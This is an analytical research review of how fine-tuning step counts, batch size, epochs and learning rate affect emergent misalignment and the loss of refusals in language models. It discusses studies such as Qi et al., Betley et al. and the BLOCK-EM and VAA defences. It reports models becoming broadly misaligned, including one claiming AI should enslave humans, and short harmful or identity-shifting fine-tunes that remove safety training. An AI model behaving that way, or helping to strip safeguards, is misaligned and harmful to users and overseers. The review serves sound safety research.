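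*On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) examined whether the number of steps or the amount of data explains how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations. It used probing, in which a simple classifier extracts linguistic information from those representations. BERT models fine-tuned on larger datasets differed more from the original, but when the researchers equalized the number of steps, models trained on different amounts of data looked similar in every layer. They attributed the larger change mainly to the number of steps and only to a small extent to the variety of the examples.

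This is compatible with the reasoning experiments, in which runs with equal step counts performed very differently, because a probe for linguistic information may not detect the change that lets a model complete a long solution. Whether steps or repetition matters more therefore depends partly on what the researcher measures.

### Dataset size and epochs in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

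In conference slides on *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that misalignment increased with dataset size but not with training for multiple epochs. The slides give no step counts for either finding, and the interpretation depends on them. If every dataset got one epoch, the larger datasets also got more steps, and a run on 6,000 examples would take about 12 times as many as a run on 500. If the smaller datasets got extra epochs to equalize the step counts, the comparison would isolate the effect of the variety of the examples.

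The finding about epochs seems to support the view that the variety of examples matters more than the number of steps, since extra epochs add steps without adding examples, but this depends on which dataset was repeated. If one epoch on 6,000 examples already brings misalignment close to its maximum, further epochs would add little, even if more steps would still increase misalignment in a run on 500 examples.

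Some evidence suggests such a maximum exists. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a later paper by the same group, describes training on the insecure-code dataset for more than one epoch. The researchers offered the model an aligned and a misaligned answer, and the log-probability of the misaligned one levelled off after the first epoch.

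They ran this experiment to check for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and starts to generalize only after many more epochs. The plateau suggests that emergent misalignment develops differently. Removing weight decay makes grokking less likely, but it had no effect on emergent misalignment. Weight decay barely changes the weights in a short fine-tuning run, so this result is unsurprising.

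Variety could still matter. The memorization formula makes it plausible that with fewer examples, more of the fall in loss can come from memorizing them and less has to come from learning what they share. If the shared element is what spreads to other topics, a small dataset would produce less misalignment at the same number of steps. The slides' two findings don't test this hypothesis.

### When misalignment appears during a run

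Checkpoints saved during the first epoch show what additional steps do before any example repeats. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, saved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model every 10 steps while training it on either secure or insecure code. The probability of misaligned answers changed quickly at first in both cases. After about 40 steps, it kept rising in the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code.

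Before step 40, the models began to differ in how securely they wrote code, but their performance on the coding task kept improving afterwards. Betley and colleagues therefore doubted that stopping early would prevent misalignment while preserving what the model had learned.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch. At a batch size of 128, this takes 43 steps, the last on only 24 examples. They trained a secure-code version and an insecure-code version of each model with two random seeds, and looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly more misaligned than the secure one.

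Only two of the models became misaligned with both seeds, and another three did with one seed. In these seven runs, the model had already learned most of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint.

| Model | Last safe step | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
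| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

The safe checkpoints retained 93% of the task performance on average, and five of the seven retained at least 90%. No example repeated during the run, so repetition cannot explain the rise in misalignment after those checkpoints.

The safety of these checkpoints is less certain than it appears in the table. A checkpoint counted as safe if the test found no significant difference, so the test could have missed a small increase in misalignment. The safe step also varied twofold between the two Qwen3-235B runs, so a stopping point chosen from one run might be too late for the next. Schreiber and Goldstein found that prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour brought out about as much misalignment in the early-stopped Qwen3-235B as in the fully trained version.

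The disagreement about early stopping may come from differences in the models or in how finely each group could measure the start of training. We can't tell which from the step numbers alone, because step 40 was nearly the end of Schreiber and Goldstein's run, and how far a step moves the weights depends on the batch size and learning rate.

Whether early stopping works also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became more misaligned. The change appeared after about 39% of training on average, and no safe checkpoint retained 90% of the task performance. The training task was to give harmful advice, which overlaps with what the misalignment test measures. Truthfulness, which is further from the training task, declined later, and early stopping avoided the decline in four of six cases while retaining at least 90%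 of the task performance.

Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect to stopping early. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the gap in alignment between the secure and insecure versions fell by 76.5%. Both methods reduce the summed learning rate, so their similar effect supports the view that misalignment depends on how far training moves the model.

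The change can also be abrupt. Turner and colleagues, whose work Betley and colleagues discuss, found a sudden transition during training when they produced emergent misalignment with one very small LoRA adapter. If such transitions are common, two runs that differ by a few steps could give very different results, and widely spaced checkpoints would not show why.

### Misalignment that returns with further epochs

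Extra epochs may matter more when something suppresses the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features that could cause misalignment in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, with a penalty for moving those features towards misalignment. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after one epoch. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

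When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers after the penalized one, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalized layer. Replacing the penalized layer's activity with the original model's removed the misalignment, so the cause lay in that layer or an earlier one.

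A new search of the same layer found more features that could produce misaligned behaviour. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower throughout the longer run. Continued training most likely strengthened features that the first penalty didn't cover. The experiment doesn't show whether this required repeated examples or only more steps.

#### The learning rate in each epoch

Comparing epochs is harder when the learning rate changes during the run. If the rate falls linearly to zero over three epochs, it has fallen by only a third after the first, and the learning rates up to that point sum to 1.67 times those of a complete one-epoch run with the same peak. The first checkpoint of the long run has therefore had stronger training than the short run, even though both have finished one epoch.

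In a three-epoch run with linear decay, the epochs contribute 56%, 33% and 11% of the summed learning rate, so a curve that flattens in the third epoch may reflect the schedule more than any limit to what the model can learn. A constant rate avoids this problem because each epoch adds the same amount. If the constant rate is half the peak, its sum after one epoch equals that of a one-epoch run with linear decay.

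### Safeguards under continued training

Anyone who downloads a model's released weights can choose how long to fine-tune them. Several research groups have proposed defences meant to preserve a model's refusals under harmful fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of these defences last. They applied each defence to four models and fine-tuned the results on harmful data at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used 9,000 examples for three epochs at a batch size of 8, or 3,375 steps.

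All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended version's 0.528.

VAA, a defence that trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, worked on one model, Zephyr-7B, where it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the harmful training. But it also lowered general capability, which was 0.425 for the defended model before that training, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. On Qwen3-8B with VAA at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Training that made a model more harmful therefore did not always leave it useful.

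In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, so the safeguards could fail without repeated passes over the data. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence protects the model only near its released weights or against a short simulated attack, and that further steps take the model beyond what the defence covers. The results are consistent with this explanation, but harmfulness scores alone don't measure how far the weights moved.

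The learning-rate schedule limits what we can learn from the later epochs. The rate rose over the first 337 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. If it ended at zero, the first epoch contributed 54% of the summed learning rate, the second 39% and the third only 7%. The third epoch was therefore a weak test of whether VAA would continue to hold on Zephyr. Each combination of model, defence and learning rate was also run with only one random seed, so small differences between defences mean little, but an increase in all 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

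### Why some runs level off and others change late

Misalignment plateaued after one epoch in Betley and colleagues' experiment and rose late in Schreiber and Goldstein's, but both results can fit the same kind of curve. Misalignment stays low at first, rises once training has moved the model far enough, and levels off when the model has learned the data or the learning rate has become very small. The number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size, so an epoch can end at any point on this curve.

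A penalty or defence can delay or reduce the rise in misalignment or harmfulness. Without BLOCK-EM's penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned after one epoch, but with it, much of the increase came in later epochs. Most of the defences for open-weight models seem to have delayed the rise less, since harmfulness still increased in the first epoch.

If this account is right, extra epochs should matter most when the first epoch changes the model only a little, as often happens with a hundred examples and a large batch. They should matter less after thousands of steps. The studies differ in models, data and measures of misalignment, so they cannot confirm a single curve. A stronger test would apply Kopiczko and colleagues' design to emergent misalignment, comparing repeated and new examples at the same number of steps and giving each run its own learning-rate schedule.

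## What do the safety experiments show once their steps are counted?

Safety researchers usually describe a fine-tuning run by its number of examples and epochs. Counting optimizer steps changes the meaning of some well-known results, because runs that seem to differ only in their data or batch size often differ in their number of steps too. Much of this research began with *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), which showed that a short fine-tuning run can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

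The safety experiments used fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each fine-tuned model responded to 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which GPT-4 gives only when the model carries out the request in full. With 330 instructions, one answer changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

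### A few examples and a few steps

In the best-known experiment, Llama was trained for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Another used 10 "identity-shifting" examples, which contained nothing harmful but taught the model to see itself as an obedient assistant. Both used full fine-tuning with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Steps | Harmfulness rate |
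|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Harmful | 50 | 5 | 25 | 80.3% |
| Harmful | 100 | 5 | 50 | 80.0% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 3 | 3 | 54.2% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 5 | 5 | 72.1% |
| Identity-shifting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 68.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3% on the first experiment's prompts and 0% on the second's. Qi and colleagues point out that the run on 10 harmful examples took only five steps. At this learning rate, five steps can change a typical weight by at most a few percent.

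Going from 10 to 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 50% to 80%, but it also raised the number of steps from 5 to 50. The increase could come from more varied examples, longer training or both, and no 50-step run on 10 examples was done to separate them. The effect had levelled off by 25 steps. Doubling both the examples and the steps after that changed the result by one answer.

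The identity-shifting runs show the effect of step count more clearly because they all used the same 10 examples. Two more steps, from three to five, raised the number of fully harmful answers from 179 to 238. After another five steps the number was 225, a difference small enough to be chance.

A falling learning rate probably doesn't explain why the harmfulness rate stopped rising. Later researchers who followed the same settings used a schedule that repeatedly multiplies the learning rate by 0.85. If the schedule did this after every epoch, the learning rate summed over training grew by 44% between three and five epochs and by another 44% between five and ten, yet harmfulness rose substantially only between three and five.

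After five steps, the harmful examples gave a rate of 50.0% and the identity-shifting ones 72.1%. Both experiments used the same batch size and learning rate, so the number of steps can't explain this gap. But the experiments differed in their test prompts as well as their training data, because the identity-shifted model received its new identity again during testing.

The steps cannot be counted for GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI's service let users choose only the number of epochs. Five epochs on 10 examples could mean anything from 5 to 50 steps, depending on the batch size. The harmfulness rate after identity-shifting was 7.3% at three epochs, 49.1% at five and 87.3% at ten. Llama's much higher rate at three epochs doesn't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more resistant, since OpenAI's service may have used a lower learning rate.

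### Smaller batches in benign fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One of their datasets was Alpaca, which has about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples and trained Llama for one epoch on the remaining 50,100 or so. The official recipe used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They then tried smaller batches and a higher learning rate.

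| Batch size | Approximate steps | Harmfulness rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Harmfulness rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

The average harmfulness score followed much the same pattern, ranging from 1.79 to 2.18 at the lower learning rate and from 2.52 to 3.28 at the higher one. Qi and colleagues suggest that smaller batches and higher learning rates produce "larger and unstable gradient updates", which push the model further from its safety training.

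A simpler explanation for the effect of batch size is that the run at 16 took eight times as many steps as the run at 128. Because the dataset and the number of epochs were fixed, halving the batch size doubled the number of steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of noisier gradients, and testing more batch sizes in the same way would not help.

The part of their explanation about larger updates fits the learning rate better than the batch size. With Adam, a smaller batch makes the gradient noisier but hardly lengthens a typical step, while a higher learning rate lengthens each step. The evidence on learning rate is also clearer, because the comparison holds batch size and step count fixed. At every batch size, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harmfulness rate.

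*DataRx* (2026), a study of selecting safer fine-tuning data, reports a similar result for training on specific tasks. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models tested. The models also learned more of the tasks at the higher rate, with better accuracy on most of them.

#### Ordering the runs by expected movement

The linear-loss model gives a rough prediction of how far each of the eight Alpaca runs moved the weights. When noise dominates and the number of epochs is fixed, the shared drift is proportional to the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. The table sorts the runs by this prediction, scaled so that the smallest value is 1.

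| Learning rate | Batch size | Summed learning rate | Predicted drift | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 0.008 | 1.0 | 16.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 15.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 20.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 0.020 | 2.5 | 34.2% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 0.063 | 2.8 | 23.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 0.039 | 3.5 | 31.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 0.078 | 5.0 | 37.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 0.157 | 7.1 | 46.4% |

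Harmfulness rises with predicted drift, except in the run with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, which was more harmful than its predicted drift would imply. Step count alone ranks the runs poorly by harmfulness. The batch-size-128 run took about 390 steps and had a harmfulness rate of 34.2%, while the run with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16 took about 3,130 steps and had a rate of 23.6%. The summed learning rate ranks the runs better than step count does, but worse than predicted drift.

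This is a calculation after the fact on eight runs, so it is only suggestive. It also doesn't show whether the direction of the movement or its randomness causes the damage, because the model predicts the same order for both.

#### Adding steps through epochs

Qi and colleagues also trained on Alpaca for three and five epochs at the official settings, which partly tests the step-count explanation. The harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch (about 390 steps), 16.7% after three (about 1,170) and 13.0% after five (about 1,960). Five times as many steps did not make Llama more harmful. But a single epoch at a batch size of 32, with about 1,570 steps, gave a rate of 20.6%.

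If only step count mattered, the five-epoch run should have been at least as harmful as the run with smaller batches. But besides using larger batches, the five-epoch run repeated its examples, and its learning rate may have fallen after each epoch. Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting made the model worse at producing harmful answers too.

### Comparisons between methods and datasets

Step counts also affect how to interpret comparisons that don't appear to involve batch size. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues compare full fine-tuning with LoRA and two other methods that train a small number of added parameters, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning. After one epoch on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 16.1% with full fine-tuning and between 24.8% and 26.4% with the other three. A reader could conclude that those three methods damage safety more.

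However, the lighter methods used a batch size of 16 and full fine-tuning used 128, so the lighter methods took about 3,130 steps and full fine-tuning took about 390. Full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, which removes most of the gap. The learning rates also differed, as they should for methods that train different parameters, so even this comparison doesn't show that the methods are equally safe.

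The order was different on 100 harmful examples. Full fine-tuning reached 80.0% in 50 steps, LoRA 80.6% in 100, LLaMA-Adapter 67.6% in 200, and prefix tuning 42.4% in 300. Steps are evidently not equivalent across methods.

The number of steps also varied between the benign datasets. Each run lasted one epoch at a batch size of 128, so larger datasets took more steps.

| Dataset | Examples | Approximate steps | Harmfulness rate |
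|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions written by people) | 14,624 | 114 | 12.1% |
| Alpaca | 50,100 | 390 | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 80,000 | 625 | 18.8% |

Harmfulness rises with the number of steps, but the datasets also differ in content, and the last one turns Llama into a model that also takes images. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that when two datasets differ in size and the batch size and epochs are fixed, a difference in safety could come from the content or from the number of training steps. They cut Alpaca down to the size of Dolly in their experiments so that training took equally long on both.

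The content of a dataset can matter a great deal, even between datasets of the same size. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmful requests without using any of a list of refusal phrases. The rate was 15.96% after training on Dolly and 0% after training on a similar number of examples from Orca, another instruction dataset. With about 50,000 examples, it was 18.46% for Alpaca and 0.19% for Orca. Unless the training settings also differed, the number of steps explains almost none of these differences.

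### When more steps did less harm

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a case where harm seems to rise with the number of steps and then fall, whereas the results so far could fit a rise that levels off. They used a scoring method to pick the 100 harmless Dolly examples they expected to weaken safety most. After Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on these, its average harmfulness score was 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random examples.

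They then repeated the training with batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and found that harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20. In their appendix, they report that they trained for five epochs by default and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in their initial experiments. They also report that the server had two GPUs and that some batch sizes were per device, so the number of steps has two possible values.

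| Stated batch size | Steps if this is the total | Steps if it is per device on two GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 125 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 40 | 15 | 10 |

These counts include the short last batch. Harm peaks at 25 to 50 steps on one reading and at 15 to 25 on the other. Either way, the run with by far the most steps was not the most harmful. The small number of steps can easily explain the decline in harm at a batch size of 40, but the decline at batch sizes of 2 and 5 contradicts the view that more steps always mean more harm.

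One possible reason is that long training on 100 examples damages the model's general ability. GPT-4 gives a high harmfulness score only to an answer that carries out the request, so a model that writes poor answers scores lower even if it no longer refuses. Guan and colleagues' models had already lost some ability at the standard settings. Their average score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 5.40 to 3.48 after training on the selected Dolly examples.

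Batch size may also have changed which examples had the most influence. If the code averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, larger batches give long answers more weight. This could matter because answer length strongly affected the results. When Guan and colleagues trained on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, the model became very harmful but gave only very short answers.

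The pattern could also be partly chance. Guan and colleagues ran the experiments in their main results table three times, with standard deviations of 0.10 for the selected Dolly examples and 0.26 for the Alpaca ones, but they don't report repeated runs for the batch-size test. With only five batch sizes and an unknown spread between runs, the exact position of the peak is unreliable, and the decline at small batches needs replication.

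Another of their tests changed the number of selected examples. Harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined gradually, even though adding examples also adds steps when the batch size and number of epochs are fixed. Guan and colleagues suggest that larger selections include more examples that have little to do with harmfulness, so the added steps used different data.

#### The opposite result on mixed data

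In another experiment in the same paper, Llama trained for one epoch on 2,000 Dolly examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Replacing just 1% of these with selected examples made the model considerably more harmful, and the effect was much larger with smaller batches. Guan and colleagues conclude that users with little computing power may face greater risks, since they tend to use small batches.

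Those users would also take more steps, since one epoch on 2,000 examples takes 125 steps at a batch size of 16 but 16 steps at a batch size of 128. If the number of steps is the cause, users with small GPUs could reduce the risk by training for less time or at a lower learning rate, without hardware that fits a larger batch.

The two results may come from different parts of the same curve. The mixed-data runs made a single pass at a low learning rate, so more steps could still increase harm. The runs on 100 selected examples made five passes, probably at a higher learning rate, and those with the smallest batches may have gone past the peak. The experiments also differ in their data, so this explanation is a guess.

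Further training on unrelated data can restore some safety. Guan and colleagues took models trained on the 100 selected examples and trained them further on 2,000 clinical questions and answers, for one epoch at a batch size of 16, so each second run took 125 steps. The harmfulness score afterwards was 3.39 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.20 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Higher learning rates left the model less harmful over the same number of steps, though its score stayed well above the 1.31 of a model trained only on the clinical data.

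### Why studies disagree about epochs

Researchers have found different effects of additional epochs on safety. Qi and colleagues saw a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose with each epoch. Fraser and colleagues point out this contrast. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. In all four combinations, harmfulness rose early in training and then either kept rising or stayed level.

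They trained with LoRA for five epochs at a batch size of 64, which takes 229 steps per epoch and 1,145 in total, fewer than the roughly 1,960 in Qi and colleagues' five-epoch run. Both studies used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but that rate has a much weaker effect with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

Fraser and colleagues' models had therefore probably received much weaker training after one epoch than Qi and colleagues' Llama. This would have left Fraser and colleagues' models more room to change in later epochs, which could explain why their harmfulness sometimes kept rising. The studies also used different models and tests, so the disagreement could have other causes.

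The learning rate also mattered in Kim and colleagues' epoch experiment. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of unsafe answers was high early in training and stayed high over further epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, they report that the share fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, while general helpfulness stayed about the same or improved. They interpret this as evidence that a lower rate lets training converge to a model that is both useful and safe.

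*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares one epoch with three in small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on harmless data in various languages. In English tests, the two extra epochs usually had little effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests. For some models, a little fine-tuning had already undone most of the safety training. In tests in the language of the training data, the models sometimes complied less after the extra epochs, possibly because they had become less capable.

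Several of these results fit the same kind of curve as emergent misalignment, rising, then levelling off, and sometimes falling later as the model becomes less capable. Much of the disagreement could arise because the first epoch ends at different points on that curve in different experiments.

### How much do results vary between identical runs?

Differences of a few percentage points are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and tested every checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public safety benchmark. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, even though they had the same data, settings and number of steps.

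That nine-percentage-point range is larger than the 7.5-point difference between batch sizes of 16 and 128 in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca test at the lower learning rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Fraser and colleagues chose their most variable case, used a much smaller model and probably included randomness from generating the answers. Qi and colleagues avoided most of that randomness by having the model choose its most likely next token each time.

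Qi and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no error bars. The limited number of test prompts alone gives a harmfulness rate of 16% a margin of error of about four percentage points. The difference between 15.8% and 16.1% comes from a single answer. The overall trend is more convincing, because the smallest batch size produced the highest harmfulness rate at both learning rates, and the gap at the higher learning rate was 12.2 points.

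Fraser and colleagues also tested the same model five times with some randomness in its answers. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Repeating the test can average out this variation, but it does not show how much scores would differ after another training run.

### Does noise explain the effect of small batches?

If small batches are harmful because their updates are unstable, random movement of the weights should be enough to damage safety. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, without any training. With noise of standard deviation 0.004, the model's safety disappeared, while its general helpfulness declined only slowly. Refusals therefore seem more fragile than other abilities.

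The noise in an ordinary fine-tuning run is probably smaller. For Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs, the linear-loss model gives a random spread of about 0.0004 at the official settings and 0.0028 in the most harmful run, which used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. Both figures are probably too high, because much of the noise in shuffled batches cancels over a full epoch. Noise might have contributed to the harm in the most harmful run, but it is a weak explanation for the harm at the official settings.

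An experiment by Fraser and colleagues also suggests that direction matters more. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written before fine-tuning. The number of examples, and therefore of steps, stayed the same. Models trained on the new answers were much less harmful than those trained on the originals, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning.

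This may be because a model has little to learn from its own answers. If the answers are random samples from the model's own probabilities, their gradients average to zero at the start of training, though the gradient of any single batch usually isn't zero. Adam rescales these noisy gradients and still updates the weights. Fraser and colleagues' run was therefore close to a test of gradient noise with no consistent direction, and it did little damage. But a batch size of 64 and a low learning rate for LoRA kept the noise small, so small-batch full fine-tuning could behave differently.

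### The closest tests at equal step counts

Kim and colleagues come closest to separating batch size from training length. They argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm that others attribute to benign data. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, tuning these settings lowered the share of unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89.

Kim and colleagues started from a run that already used a small batch. They describe their settings as the same as Qi and colleagues', but their batch size was 16 (eight examples on each of two GPUs), while Qi and colleagues used 128 in their benign runs. Both groups trained the same model on Alpaca at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, then tested it on the same 520 public prompts by searching the answers for refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues found 5.2% unsafe answers, and Kim and colleagues found 18.46%.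 If both runs lasted one epoch, the run with more unsafe answers took eight times as many steps.

Kim and colleagues compared batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256 and found fewer unsafe answers with larger batches. They extended the training with larger batches to as many as five epochs so that slower learning would not explain the result. But five epochs on Dolly at a batch size of 256 take only about 285 steps, less than a third of the roughly 900 steps in one epoch at a batch size of 16.

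Kim and colleagues point out that general helpfulness was similar across these runs. This is limited evidence that the large-batch models had learned enough, because a run that barely changed the model would also keep both its helpfulness and its refusals. Guan and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of 5.40 for the original Llama model, higher than either score after fine-tuning on Dolly.

Their gradient-accumulation test on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B is more useful. It compares 1, 5, 10 and 20 accumulation passes, and the plotted runs lasted 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs. More accumulation gave fewer unsafe answers. If each run's epoch count matched its number of passes, all four runs took about the same number of steps, and the result would be evidence that larger batches are safer at equal step counts.

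The learning-rate schedule complicates this result. Kim and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.85 at regular intervals. If they did this after each epoch, the later epochs of a long run changed the model very little.

| Accumulation passes | Epochs | Steps relative to the first run | Summed learning rate relative to the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 74% |
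| 10 | 10 | 100% | 54% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 32% |

The run with the largest batches would then have had only a third of the summed learning rate of the run with the smallest. It also trained on each example 20 times instead of once. Weaker training or repetition could therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of larger batches, even though the runs had the same number of steps.

No published safety experiment seems to vary only the batch size while keeping the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule fixed. *Evil Spectra*, a study of emergent misalignment, does vary batch size, but as part of a broad sweep of Qwen3 models, datasets and optimizers. The choice of optimizer had the largest effect, with a sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest misalignment rates. Step counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing runs that use different optimizers, even when the model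 and data are the same.

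## Can fine-tuning strength be measured directly?

A researcher who has the trained model can measure how low its training loss fell, how far its weights moved or how much its outputs changed. Step count, batch size and learning rate are inputs to the run, and the summed learning rate only limits how far each weight can move. Of the three measurements, output change has predicted forgetting best, but none has a scale that carries over reliably from one dataset to another.

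### Training loss

Measuring training loss takes almost no extra computation because the training code already calculates it. However, the logged values are a poor measure of a short run. Each is calculated on a single batch before the model is updated on that batch, so the last value in a five-step run is the loss after only four updates. Running the finished model once over the whole training set gives a more accurate figure.

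Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared training loss with emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on insecure code, bad financial, medical or car-maintenance advice, and chemistry answers from a public website. Judge models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to other questions from 0 to 100. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss, so halving the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 added about as much misalignment as halving it again to 0.25. In some cases, such as Phi-4 on financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and levelled off, so it was of little use for distinguishing one run from another.

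*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then tested whether the learning-rate schedule could break this link by training one Qwen model on the financial advice with cosine decay, cosine decay with restarts, and cyclic schedules, in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. The paper's conference abstract gives the total as 29 schedules. For each set of questions, the table shows the largest gap in alignment score between two runs where the run with the lower loss also had the better score.

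| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment score | Correlation between loss and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The 16-point gap is probably mostly noise. Twenty-nine runs form 406 pairs, and the largest gap among so many pairs will tend to come from runs that scored unusually high or low by chance. The gap also shrank as the number of questions grew. On general user questions, it fell from 9.9 points with 24 questions to 4.1 with 200.

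On this model and dataset, the schedule plausibly affects misalignment only through the loss, although the 29 schedules may amount to fewer distinct tests because cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the same is true of step count, because the cosine runs all took about 300 steps and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of runs of different lengths. On general user questions, the correlation of 0.51 also means that a linear fit to the loss explains only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

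#### Loss and step count as predictors of forgetting

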